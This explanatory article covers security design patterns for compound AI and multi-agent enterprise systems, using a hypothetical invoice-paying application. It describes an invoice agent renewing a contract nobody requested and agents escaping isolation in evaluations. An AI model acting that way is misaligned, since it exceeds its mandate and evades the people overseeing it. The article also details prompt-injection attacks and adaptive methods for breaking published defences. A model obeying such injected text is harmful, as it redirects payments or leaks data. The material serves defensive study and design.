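# Security design patterns for compound AI systems and multi-agent deployments in enterprises

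## How compound AI systems are built and how attacks and failures enter them

A compound AI system is an application in which several models, retrieval systems, tools and ordinary programs work together. For example, a customer-service application might look up an order, draft an answer with one model, check the draft with another and then issue a refund. A chatbot that only passes each question to one language model and prints the reply is not a compound system. Security design patterns for these systems are recurring ways of arranging components, permissions and checks so that one bad component cannot do much harm through the others. Enterprises need them because the components often share data and credentials, so text that misleads the component that reads e-mail can cause the component that holds the bank login to make a payment.

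The term "compound AI system" comes from a post titled *The shift from models to compound AI systems*, in which Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues (2024) observed that the best results in AI increasingly came from systems with multiple components. *SoK* (Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of threats to these systems, describes a typical pipeline. One step refines the user's query, a retrieval step fetches facts from a database, one or more models write the answer, and a last step checks it for safety and accuracy. Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues worry that weaknesses in different layers combine. For example, a bug in a software library may look harmless while outsiders have no access to the library, but a model that takes their questions and calls the library gives them a way to exploit the bug.

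### An accounts-payable application

Many compound systems now contain agents, which are language models that run in a loop, choosing and calling tools to carry out a task. A tool is a function the agent uses to interact with the world outside it. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates tools that retrieve information from tools that change something, such as a file or a bank balance. The harness is the software that connects the model to its instructions, context, tools and execution environment. It does not isolate anything by itself, as OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes. An orchestrator, often itself an agent, divides a task and assigns the parts to other agents, called sub-agents. Many of these connections use two standards. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) gives agents a common way to discover and call tools, and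 Agent2Agent (A2A) lets agents hand tasks to one another.

A hypothetical company uses a compound AI system to pay invoices it receives by e-mail. A router sends routine invoices to a cheap model and unusual ones to a stronger model. An orchestrator splits the work among three agents. The mail agent reads supplier e-mail, the records agent queries vendor records, and the payment agent makes payments. The developers gave all three agents the same service account, so the records agent can alter records it only needs to read.

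An attacker can redirect a payment without any agent exceeding its permissions. For example, the attacker sends an e-mail that appears to come from a regular supplier and contains an invoice and an instruction to change the supplier's bank details. The mail agent includes the instruction in its summary. The orchestrator treats it as part of the task and assigns it to the records agent, which updates the bank details. The payment agent then pays the invoice into the attacker's account.

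Failures can also occur without an attacker. OpenAI describes an invoice agent that finds a document-signing subscription about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. The vendor may be approved and the amount within the limit, but the renewal is a contract that nobody asked for. A human clerk would recognise a new commitment and refer it to a manager, and conventional software would stop because the case fell outside its rules. The agent can carry on because it has the flexibility the company bought it for.

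False data that contains no instructions falls between these two cases and is easy to overlook. Kim and colleagues count it as a separate way into the system. If an invoice states the wrong account number, a filter for suspicious commands finds nothing to flag, and the payment goes to the wrong account.

### Why a model cannot reliably keep instructions and data apart

The bank-details e-mail is a prompt injection, which is text in the material a model reads that makes it follow an attacker's instructions. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C traces the problem to how developers build prompts. Developers combine their own instructions with untrusted content, then treat the model's response as if there were a robust boundary between the two.

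SQL injection is a similar fault in databases. An attacker types a database command into a form field meant for a surname, and a poorly written program runs it. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the surname to the database separately, so that the database cannot interpret the surname as a command. A language model has no separate channels for instructions and data. It receives the developer's instructions, the clerk's request and the supplier's e-mail as one sequence of tokens, or fragments of text, and predicts the next token from everything before it.

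Developers label the parts of that sequence and train models to rank some labels above others. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls delimiters, role labels and written warnings useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, examined models' internal activations to find out why the labels fail. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each of the labels that mark a speaker, such as the user, a tool or the model's own reasoning, and trained a simple classifier to recognise the label from the activations. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the label's effect. They then applied it to a conversation about gardening processed by gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and found that the style of the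 text overrode its label. For passages of reasoning, the classifier put the average probability of "reasoning" at 85% under the correct labels, 83% with no labels, and 85% when they labelled the entire conversation as user text. In that last case, it put the probability of "user" for the same passages at 2%.

The same measure predicted real failures. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% when the model showed the least confusion about who was speaking to 70% when it showed the most. The newest model family in the paper's attack tests was GPT-5, released in August 2025, so these rates are a poor guide to current models. The mechanism is a more durable finding because newer models still take in instructions and data as a single stream.

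Better training may not close the gap. David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully mitigate prompt injection in the way that parameterised queries mitigate SQL injection. This is unproven, but a designer can act on a weaker claim: nobody can currently guarantee that a given model will keep instructions and data apart, and attackers who adapt to a defence have often got past it.

### The confused deputy

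David C advises treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy" instead of thinking of prompt injection as code injection. The phrase adapts the older idea of a confused deputy, a component that uses its own authority on behalf of a requester who lacks that authority. The standard example is a compiler.

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a commercial timesharing company, which let many customers share one computer. Customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics on its own use in a file in its home directory, so the company had given it a licence to write there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. A customer learned the billing file's name and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had a licence for that directory,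 and the billing information was lost.

Hardy argues that the failure occurred because the compiler drew authority from two sources, the customer and its home licence, and had no way to specify which one to use for a given write. The code was correct when its programmers wrote it, but became wrong when somebody added the licence.

Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, states the condition in terms of sets. Let a privilege be a pair (o, r), an operation o on a resource r, and let Priv(p) be the set of privileges that a party p holds. A confused deputy occurs when there are a user U, a deputy D and a privilege (o, r) such that:

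1. (o, r) ∉ Priv(U): the user lacks the privilege;
2. (o, r) ∈ Priv(D): the deputy holds it;
3. U sends a request to D;
4. as a consequence of that request, D executes (o, r).

The bank-details e-mail fits the definition of a confused deputy. The sender is U, the agents under their shared service account are D, and the privilege is (write, bank details). The contract renewal does not fit if the person who started the agent is a finance director with the power to sign contracts, because condition 1 then fails. The company still has a contract that nobody requested, and defences that only compare the requester's privileges with the deputy's will miss this problem.

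Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to write to it. The customer passes the compiler a capability for the output file. A customer who isn't allowed to write to the billing file has no capability for it, and so can't pass one to the compiler. This works because the compiler reliably uses each capability for its intended purpose. A language model that holds several kinds of authority cannot be relied on to do this, so the software around it has to keep them separate.

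### Least privilege and complete mediation

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) proposed eight design principles, including two that apply to that surrounding software. Least privilege requires every program and user to operate with the fewest privileges the job needs. Saltzer and Schroeder proposed it mainly to limit the damage from accidents or errors, rather than to stop attackers. Under complete mediation, "every access to every object must be checked for authority." They add that the system therefore needs a foolproof way to identify the source of every request and must update any remembered permission when the underlying authority changes.

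The accounts-payable application breaks both. Its records agent has write permission but only needs to read. If the developers removed that permission, the bank details would stay unchanged even if the fraudulent e-mail misled every model in the application. The agents also share a service account, so the database cannot identify which agent made a request or on whose behalf.

Least privilege has a limit here because the unwanted renewal is a payment to an approved vendor, and the payment agent needs permission to make such payments for its legitimate work. OpenAI proposes limiting the agent's authority to the current task and requiring independent approval for any new commitment.

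*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, examines eleven attacks on commercial products and links them to failures of these old principles. It classes all eleven as failures to control where information flows, more than half as failures of least privilege, and three as failures of complete mediation. The researchers chose the cases to support a position, so the counts don't indicate how common each failure is, but they do show that familiar faults explain a good deal of what has gone wrong with agents.

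### Five places to put a control

*Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu et al., 2026) sorts the research on agent security by five boundaries. At each boundary, text or authority passes from one part of the system to another, so a designer can install a check there.

| Boundary | What should hold | In the accounts-payable application |
|---|---|---|
| User and agent | User input remains a request and gains no control over the system's rules | A clerk can ask for a payment but cannot rewrite the payment policy |
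| Agent and tool | Tool descriptions and outputs inform the agent without commanding it | Text inside a vendor record triggers no action |
| Agent and execution | Something checks a decision before it takes effect | A gateway examines payee, amount and purpose before money moves |
| Agent and agent | A message from one agent is a contribution with no authority of its own | The mail agent's summary cannot authorise a change of bank details |
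| System and environment | Outside content remains an observation | A supplier's e-mail supplies claims for the company to verify |

Jing and colleagues count a boundary crossing as a violation only when what crosses carries more trust, authority, capability or access to stored state than the boundary allows. They assign each failure to the earliest boundary it violates and treat later violations as the spread of that failure. The bank-details e-mail is therefore a failure at the boundary between system and environment, even though the loss occurs at the payment gateway. The renewal is a failure at the boundary between agent and execution, because no outside text was involved and an action took effect without a check.

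Designers can use the rule to decide where to repair first. Jing and colleagues concede that applying it takes judgement. For example, a poisoned invoice that has sat in the vendor database for a month and comes back through a lookup tool could fit either of two categories. One strong boundary also does not secure the whole system, because a compromise can enter elsewhere and spread from agent to agent. According to the survey, benchmarks are relatively mature for attacks through users and outside content, but much less systematic for execution and for traffic between agents, the two areas where the accounts-payable application does its most consequential work.

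### Assuming that any model may be taken over

Most of the design patterns assume that an attacker may gain control of the output of any model in the system, including the orchestrator and any model that checks the others. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) compares the model to a computer user who falls for a phishing e-mail. An agent's security mechanisms should hold whatever its model does, just as an operating system should stay secure whatever its users do.

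The model therefore cannot be the part that enforces the rules. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) compares enforcement to the no-execute bit, a hardware feature that stops a processor from running data as code. The bit works every time, and it is hard to imagine memory protection built on one that only usually worked. In an agentic system, a policy enforcement point, which is code outside the model, allows or refuses each action. This code, the policy, the sandbox and the other parts that security depends on form the trusted computing base. Designers try to keep that base small, and they also have to build it to withstand the model's attempts to bypass it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, in which agents in internal evaluations got around their isolation through shared infrastructure.

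*Bounded Agents* (2026) treats model outputs, tool outputs, messages from sub-agents and natural-language instructions from any source as data, never as authorisation. Authority comes only from a signed record that the infrastructure holds. If the orchestrator tells the payment agent that the finance director has approved a transfer, the message does not authorise the transfer, and the gateway checks the approval service for the approval.

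David C passes on a simpler rule of thumb from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from a party, its privileges drop to that party's level. For example, a supplier is allowed to submit an invoice but not to edit vendor records, so a model that has read the supplier's email must not edit them either.

The assumption is useful in practice because the enforcement point can block a forbidden action without determining whether the model was manipulated, made an honest error or has a misaligned objective. But this protection is only as good as the policy being enforced. A phone app does one fixed job, so its developer can list its permissions in advance, whereas an agent receives its task in ordinary language, and the task may change partway through. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes turning such a request into a correct formal policy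 as an open research problem. If a gateway's policy checks only vendor and amount, it will allow a subscription renewal that passes both checks, even if the agent should not have renewed it.

Designers who assume that a model may fail have to ask how much damage it could do. OpenAI distinguishes the reachable surface, meaning everything an agent can read, change or contact, from the effective blast radius, the harm still possible once all controls are enforced. It adds the maximum completed effect, the worst outcome the agent can produce before another independent decision. Suppose the payment gateway requires human approval above €5,000 and the bank accepts 200 payments a day. The exposure is €1 million a day, because nothing interrupts a run of payments at the threshold. A cap on the daily total would reduce it more than a lower limit on each payment. Leaks of confidential data are harder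 to limit this way, because approval before an e-mail goes out does not undo the agent's earlier reading of the records or block other routes by which the data might leave.

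## Filters and hardened models, and how defences are tested

Designers who assume an attacker may take over any model still have reason to make the takeover harder. Some defences work on the model itself or on the text that enters and leaves it, and a company can add them without rebuilding the rest of its application. Many of these defences stopped nearly every attack in their first published tests, then failed when other researchers attacked them with more effort.

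### Markers, training and filters

The simplest defence is to change the prompt. Spotlighting adds markers that help the model distinguish trusted instructions from outside text, such as a supplier's e-mail. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the e-mail, in case the model is no longer following it. Both depend on the model following these cues, but Ye and colleagues found that the style of a text can affect how a model treats it more than its label does.

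Adversarial training changes the model itself. The developer generates prompt injections, runs the model on them and rewards it for finishing the user's task without obeying the injected text. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model trained to write such attacks through self-play, in which an attacking and a defending model train against each other. OpenAI uses the weaknesses the attacking model finds to make its other models more robust.

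An input classifier is a separate model, often a small one, that labels each incoming text as clean or suspicious before the agent acts on it. According to Google's *How Gemini Apps help protect users from malicious content & prompt injection*, if someone asks for a summary of several e-mails and one of them is malicious, Gemini may show a warning, leave out the suspicious content or decline to answer. An output filter checks the model's response. It can be another model or a few lines of ordinary code that search for forbidden strings.

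Some defences depend on something the attacker does not know. MELON, for example, runs the agent a second time, replacing the clerk's request with a harmless request for a summary. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the call probably came from the retrieved text rather than the clerk, so MELON flags it.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that these defences share a weakness. Each decides whether to block a retrieved text based only on features of that text, such as its wording, its format or how the agent behaves after reading it, and ignores what the clerk asked the agent to do. An attacker whose e-mail is blocked can therefore reword it until the defence accepts it, while still asking for the same change of bank details.

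He and colleagues prefer to check whether the agent's next action follows from the user's request, which the attacker cannot rewrite. This should help most when the request is specific. If the clerk has made a broad request, such as asking the system to deal with the morning's supplier e-mails, a change of bank details may look like part of the task.

### How AgentDojo tests an agent

Researchers often compare defences on the benchmark introduced in *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). The benchmark simulates an office suite, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and an online bank, each with its own tools and data. A user task is an ordinary request, such as paying a bill stored in a text file. An injection task is an attacker's goal, such as sending money to the attacker's account. The benchmark places the attacker's text where an outsider could plausibly have written it,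 such as the body of an e-mail, and the agent comes across it while working on the user task.

The first version has 97 user tasks and 27 injection tasks. Debenedetti and colleagues paired every user task with every injection task in the same environment, which gives 629 security cases: 40 × 6 for the office suite, 21 × 5 for Slack, 20 × 7 for travel and 16 × 9 for banking. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports over 900 combinations.

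After each run, a short program inspects the simulated environment to find out, for instance, whether money has left the account. Debenedetti and colleagues preferred this to using a language model as a judge, because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too. They report three measures:

- **Benign utility** is the number of user tasks the agent completes with no attack present, divided by the number of user tasks.
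- **Utility under attack** is the number of security cases in which the agent completes the user task without harmful side effects, divided by the number of security cases.
- **Attack success rate** is the number of security cases in which the attacker achieves the goal, divided by the number of security cases.

These measures need to be read together. An agent that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero but completes no legitimate tasks. If an agent pays the supplier as the clerk asked but then also pays the attacker, the case counts as a successful attack and adds nothing to utility under attack, even though the agent did the clerk's task.

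The models that Debenedetti and colleagues tested in their 2024 benchmark completed fewer than 66% of the user tasks even without an attack. Attacks succeeded against the best-performing agents in under 25% of cases, and adding a separate attack detector reduced this to 8%. The benchmark tests an agent with its tools, so a company cannot infer from a good score how its records agent would treat a misleading summary from its mail agent.

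### What changes when the attacker adapts

The 8% figure comes from attacks that nobody had revised to beat the detector. He et al. define a static attacker as one who writes the text in advance and never queries the target. An adaptive attacker observes how the defended agent responds and revises the text. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes an automated version of this process and notes that testing with weak attacks provides little information about how susceptible a system is.

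Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked twelve published defences this way. Three changed the prompt, three trained the model, four used classifiers, and two, including MELON, relied on information hidden from the attacker. Most were meant to stop prompt injection. The others dealt with jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get round the model's rules.

All the attacks repeated the same loop of proposing a text, scoring the result and revising the most promising attempts. One method used gradients, which indicate how a small change to the text would affect the model's output. Another trained an attacking model by reinforcement learning, and a third had a language model rewrite earlier attempts. The fourth relied on more than 500 people, who took part in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

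The original papers for most of the twelve defences reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues raised the rate above 90% for most of them. In the best-known example, AgentDojo's static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, while the automated search succeeded more than 95% of the time.

The detailed results are less uniform than that. The 1% comes from Spotlighting on one model, MetaSecAlign, which its developers had trained to resist prompt injection. The search succeeded 99% of the time against that combination. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, static attacks already succeeded 28% of the time against Spotlighting and 21% against Prompt Sandwiching. With GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded 47% and 69% of the time against the same two defences, well short of 95%.

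The table gives Nasr and colleagues' results for two of their models. They measured attack success on 80 AgentDojo cases, allowing the search up to 800 queries per case, and measured utility on the full set of user tasks.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: utility | Gemini 2.5 Pro: static attack success | Gemini 2.5 Pro: adaptive attack success | GPT-5 Mini: adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
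| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| PromptGuard (classifier) | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor (classifier) | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| Protect AI (classifier) | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PIGuard (classifier) | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |

Static attacks on GPT-5 Mini never succeeded, even with no defence in place. A company that ran only the static test would have concluded that the undefended model was as safe as the best-defended one. The table also shows that some classifiers make agents complete fewer tasks. PIGuard gave Gemini 2.5 Pro its lowest adaptive attack success rate, 71%, but the agent completed only about half as many tasks as it did without a defence. Nasr and colleagues still regard detectors as useful against unsophisticated attacks.

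Human attackers did better than the automated search. At least one participant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. The comparison somewhat favours the humans, since many people worked on each scenario and the search had a single run.

These tests also gave attackers advantages that a real attacker may lack. For example, the search received the classifier's confidence score after each attempt, but someone who e-mails fraudulent invoices may learn only whether a payment arrives. However, an attacker can test attacks on a copy of a commercial model and send the company only the text that worked. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) found that successful attacks on one web agent could also work on others without further revision. Its adaptive attacks, which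 allowed at most ten rounds of revision per page, succeeded about 92% of the time on average across 10 defence configurations for agents that work from screenshots and 11 for agents that also use the page's HTML.

He and colleagues found a smaller gap between static and adaptive attacks. On Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, the highest success rate against each defence averaged 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. The static tests covered 420 cases, but the adaptive tests used 40 that He and colleagues had selected as vulnerable, so the selection may explain part of the increase.

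Their own defence, RETA, trains the model to reason about whether its next action serves the user's task. During training, the simulated attacker is rewarded for variety as well as success, so the model learns to resist more than one trick. RETA kept the success rate of all six adaptive attacks below 10%. The result is promising, but He and colleagues tested RETA on two small models and ran the attacks themselves. Most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had also done well in their developers' tests.

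### An output filter that held

Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, report one defence that an adaptive attacker did not break. They put three secrets (an authentication token, a database access ID and an escalation code) in a chatbot's system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions. An automated attacker then tried to extract the secrets through conversation, making ten attempts per round for up to 500 rounds. In the main tests, both the attacker and the chatbot ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro with its built-in safety filters switched off.

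The test covered nine configurations, including one with no defence. An input filter that combined fixed patterns with a classifier lasted 39 rounds before the attacker obtained a critical leak. Written security rules lasted 49 rounds, and markers around the user's text lasted 84. A version of sandwiching that stated the rules at both ends of the prompt lasted 277. Most of these defences had looked much stronger after 25 rounds.

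Deep and colleagues recorded no leaks from two of the configurations in 15,000 attacks. Both included an output filter in ordinary application code, which blocked any response that contained part of the system prompt. One used the filter alone, and the other combined it with all the remaining defences. When the researchers removed the filter from the combined configuration, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, though none revealed a complete secret.

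The perfect score is due in large part to how Deep and colleagues measured leaks. Their scoring program searched for the secrets, the chatbot's name and runs of seven or more words from the system prompt. The filter also searched for exact text from the system prompt. A response that paraphrased the instructions or encoded a secret could therefore have passed the filter without the scoring program counting it as a leak. They acknowledge this gap.

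Filters are also unusually well suited to protecting known secrets, because the developer can give them a complete list of what to look for. Filtering is harder in the accounts-payable application, where a request to update a supplier's bank details looks the same whether the new account belongs to the supplier or a thief, and the company has no complete list of thieves' accounts. The test also did not cover injections in retrieved documents or harmful tool calls. Several of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing, and the paper recommends Swept AI's tools.

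The experiment supports using code to enforce a rule when developers can state exactly what the code should block. For credentials, a simpler precaution is to keep them out of the prompt so that the model has none to reveal. Deep and colleagues also recommend this.

### The case for hardened models

Developers do not claim that training makes a model invulnerable. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that hardening significantly lowered the attack success rate against Gemini without much effect on ordinary tasks, but conceded that "no model is completely immune". The company aims to make attacks more difficult and expensive, which is worthwhile, particularly if hardening avoids the loss of utility that some classifiers cause.

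OpenAI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% for robustness against direct attempts to override its instructions and 97.13% against injections in outside content, according to Cross (2026) in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*. The second score is the relevant one for an agent that reads supplier e-mail. Google DeepMind's safety report for Gemini 4 Argon covers a test that reuses attacks from a public competition. Attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude (cited in Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*).

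Outside testing also finds large differences between models. Gray Swan, the security company that ran the competition, launched a public tracker of model safety in December 2026. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, prompt injections compromised Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, and Anthropic's models did nearly as well. The rate was 94.3% for Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Gray Swan (2026) says it funds its public evaluations itself and controls the findings, although it also tests models privately for AI developers and worked with Nvidia on 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks.

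A company can therefore reduce its risk substantially by choosing a well-hardened model. The remaining risk is harder to judge, because some tests have become too easy, and a model that resists every old attack may still be seriously vulnerable to new ones. OpenAI says its latest models have saturated the commonly used tests, and in November 2026 a newer agent resisted every attack in an older test set.

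### A swarm of attacking agents

Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a stronger attacker to test whether the recent models were as robust as they appeared. They created 100 scenarios in which an agent carries out an ordinary task and the last tool result contains the attacker's text. The attack succeeds if the agent's next step is a specific, unrelated tool call with almost exactly the arguments the attacker wants. In one scenario, the attacker tries to make an agent that has just booked a tutoring session record somebody's blood pressure.

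The injected goals are mostly harmless by design, so that a model can't resist them just by recognising danger. A model asked to send a password to a stranger might refuse because the request looks dangerous, even though it has failed to separate the stranger's instructions from its data.

The attacker consists of eight teams of two agents. The agents post notes for one another and can look up the best attempts so far. Each agent may test 20 texts on the target, for a total of 320 queries per scenario. Gemini 4 Argon was both the strongest attacker and the most robust target. When attacked by itself, it resisted in 87% of scenarios after 150 queries and 66% after all 320. Gemini 3.8 Flash's resistance rate fell from 34% to 10%. Three leading open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, resisted in only 1% of scenarios after all 320 queries.

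The attacker's strength made a large difference. When Gemini Flash models ran the swarm, Gemini 4 Argon still resisted in all or nearly all scenarios after 150 queries. A model's measured robustness can therefore go out of date even if the model stays the same, because attackers get better models.

These rates do not directly measure the risk of a fraudulent payment. Kurakin and colleagues switched off the defences that Google runs outside the model, and a model may resist a suspicious bank transfer more strongly than a harmless tool call. They note, however, that an attacker could combine several harmless-looking calls into a harmful sequence. In a smaller test, they used AgentDojo's scenarios and left Google's outside defences on. With GLM-5.3 as the attacker and a limit of 25 queries, the swarm method succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios, compared with 2 for an existing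 open-source attack.

### The effect of repeated attempts

A low success rate per attempt can still produce a high chance of eventual success. Let p be the probability that one attempt succeeds and n the number of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the probability that all of them fail is (1 − p)^n, so the probability of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p = 0.01, the chance that at least one of n = 150 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^150, or about 78%. An attacker can make those attempts by sending 150 e-mails to an accounts-payable inbox that accepts mail from anyone.

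The same calculation applies to published scores. Gray Swan's figure for Gemini 4 Argon was a 2.3% attack success rate within 15 attacks. If each further batch of 15 had the same independent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten batches would be 1 − 0.977^10, or about 21%.

In practice, attempts are rarely independent, and the formula can therefore overstate the danger. For example, an average success rate of 1% could mean that attacks always succeed on one task in a hundred and never on the other 99. After 150 attempts, the attacker has still broken only one task in a hundred. Repeating the same text may also achieve little if the model responds the same way each time.

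An attacker who learns from failures has the opposite effect, because later attempts are more likely to succeed than earlier ones. The swarm results are weak evidence of this. If every query had the same independent chance of success, Gemini 4 Argon's resistance would have fallen from 87% after 150 queries to 0.87^(320/150), or about 74%, after 320. Kurakin and colleagues measured 66%. The difference is only eight scenarios out of a hundred, but it is in the direction one would expect from agents that share notes.

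A company has some control over n. It can block a sender after a few suspicious messages and withhold its reasons for rejecting them, although an attacker can change addresses or test attacks elsewhere. None of this brings p to zero, so an application that reads thousands of outside e-mails needs controls that still work after an e-mail has misled a model. Two such controls are requiring human approval and having the agent fix its plan before it reads any untrusted text. Nasr and colleagues left defences of the second kind out of their automated search because the attack was bound to fail in most of the scenarios they had selected.

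## Keeping untrusted text away from the model that chooses actions

A company can design its application so that a misled model can do little harm. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) bases six designs on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger a consequential action, meaning one with negative side effects on the system or its environment. At a minimum, an agent that has read a supplier's e-mail must not be able to call tools that could corrupt or disclose the company's data. The principle also covers what the agent writes, because a link in its reply could carry confidential data to an outside website, and a misleading summary could manipulate the next agent that reads it.

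These designs are meant to work even when nobody notices an attack, whereas a filter has to recognise an attack to stop it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues argue for the designs by reasoning about what each component can see and do. They ran no tests and report no measurements, so evidence about performance has to come from other work.

### Choosing actions before reading untrusted text

In the action-selector pattern, the model receives a request and a fixed list of actions. It chooses an action from the list, sometimes filling in a blank such as the order number in a prepared database query. Ordinary code performs the action and sends the result to the user without showing it to the model, so an injection in a vendor record never reaches the model. A malicious request can still make the model choose badly, but only from the list. However, developers have to think of every action in advance,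 and the model cannot work with anything the actions retrieve. An accounts-payable application built this way could tell a supplier when its next payment is due, but it could not read an invoice.

In the plan-then-execute pattern, the model writes a fixed list of tool calls after seeing only the trusted request. It can read the results when the tools run, but it cannot change the list in response. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant that has to send today's schedule to the user's boss. The plan contains one call to read the calendar and another to send an e-mail to the boss's address. An attacker who has planted text in a calendar entry cannot add a third call or change the recipient, but can change the body of the e-mail, because the assistant writes it after reading the calendar.

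Security engineers call this protection control-flow integrity, which means an attacker cannot alter which operations run or in what order. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) states that it holds only if the model makes the plan in a trusted state and nothing changes the plan afterwards. A fixed plan also prevents some errors that involve no attacker. For example, the agent that renewed a document-signing subscription to keep invoices moving could not have done so under a plan that contained only invoice payments.

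A fixed list of tools gives less protection when the tools on it are powerful. If a file assistant commits to using only a search command and a move command, an injection could still make it search for confidential files and move them to a public network drive. The plan should therefore also fix the arguments of each call, wherever the request supplies them. A fixed list does not suit tasks in which the right second step depends on the result of the first.

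The code-then-execute pattern replaces the list with a program, which can pass results between steps and call other models to process untrusted text. As before, an attacker who controls the data cannot add steps but can influence the contents of an e-mail the program sends.

### One isolated model per document

Map-reduce is named after a distributed computing method in which many machines each process one piece of data and a final step combines the results. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply it to an agent that finds this month's invoices in a company's files and emails them to accounting. If a single model reads all the files, instructions in one malicious file could lead it to send other documents to the attacker.

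With map-reduce, the application starts a separate model for each file. Each model processes only that file, has no harmful tools, and may answer only whether the file contains an invoice. The final step, which uses these answers, can be ordinary code, or a model with tools if code first checks that every answer has the permitted form.

At worst, a malicious file is now counted as an invoice, which its author could also achieve by sending something that looks like one. It cannot affect how the application treats any other file. This protection disappears if the model in the final step opens the files or reads their names, since an attacker may control both. The pattern also suits only tasks whose intermediate results fit a restricted form, such as a number or a category, so it doesn't work when the final step needs a summary of a supplier's complaint.

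### The dual LLM pattern

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed a more general design that can handle free text. A privileged model receives the user's request and has access to tools. A quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools, and Willison assumes it may go wrong at any moment. The controller, an ordinary program, runs both models, calls the tools and stores untrusted text in named variables.

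Willison illustrates the design with a user who asks for a summary of the latest e-mail:

1. The controller passes the request to the privileged model.
2. The privileged model asks the controller to fetch the latest e-mail and call it VAR1.
3. The controller fetches the e-mail and stores the text under that name, without showing the text to the privileged model.
4. The privileged model asks for a summary of VAR1 from the quarantined model.
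5. The controller replaces the name with the e-mail's text and sends the request to the quarantined model, which returns a summary.
6. The controller stores the summary as VAR2 and tells the privileged model only that the summary is ready.
7. The privileged model writes a reply containing the name VAR2. The controller fills in the summary and displays the reply to the user.

Programmers call this passing by reference. The privileged model can specify where a piece of text should go without reading it. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a formal study of agent defences, defines the pattern by this separation and concludes that no instruction hidden in untrusted content can make the planner call a tool.

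Willison allows an exception when the quarantined model only sorts text into a fixed set of categories. The controller can check that the output is one of those categories and then pass it to the privileged model. For example, it could safely pass on the label "invoice" or "complaint" for an e-mail. An attacker may have influenced which label was chosen, but cannot use it to send a new instruction, because the controller accepts only approved labels.

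A developer can easily break the separation accidentally if they later add a feature that feeds the quarantined model's text to the privileged model. Passing the text through other models first does not help, because each may repeat the injection. The pattern also assumes that the user's request is trustworthy, which may not be true if the user has pasted in text from elsewhere. A summary could also persuade the user to copy confidential information into an attacker's website. Willison called his proposal "pretty bad", mainly because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use.

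### How a false account number gets through

Suppose a clerk asks the accounts-payable application to pay an invoice that a supplier e-mailed. The privileged model has the controller fetch the e-mail and the quarantined model extract the account number and the amount, then calls the payment tool with the two variables. The e-mail also contains a fraudulent instruction to change the supplier's bank details. Only the quarantined model reads this instruction, and it cannot access the vendor records, so they stay unchanged.

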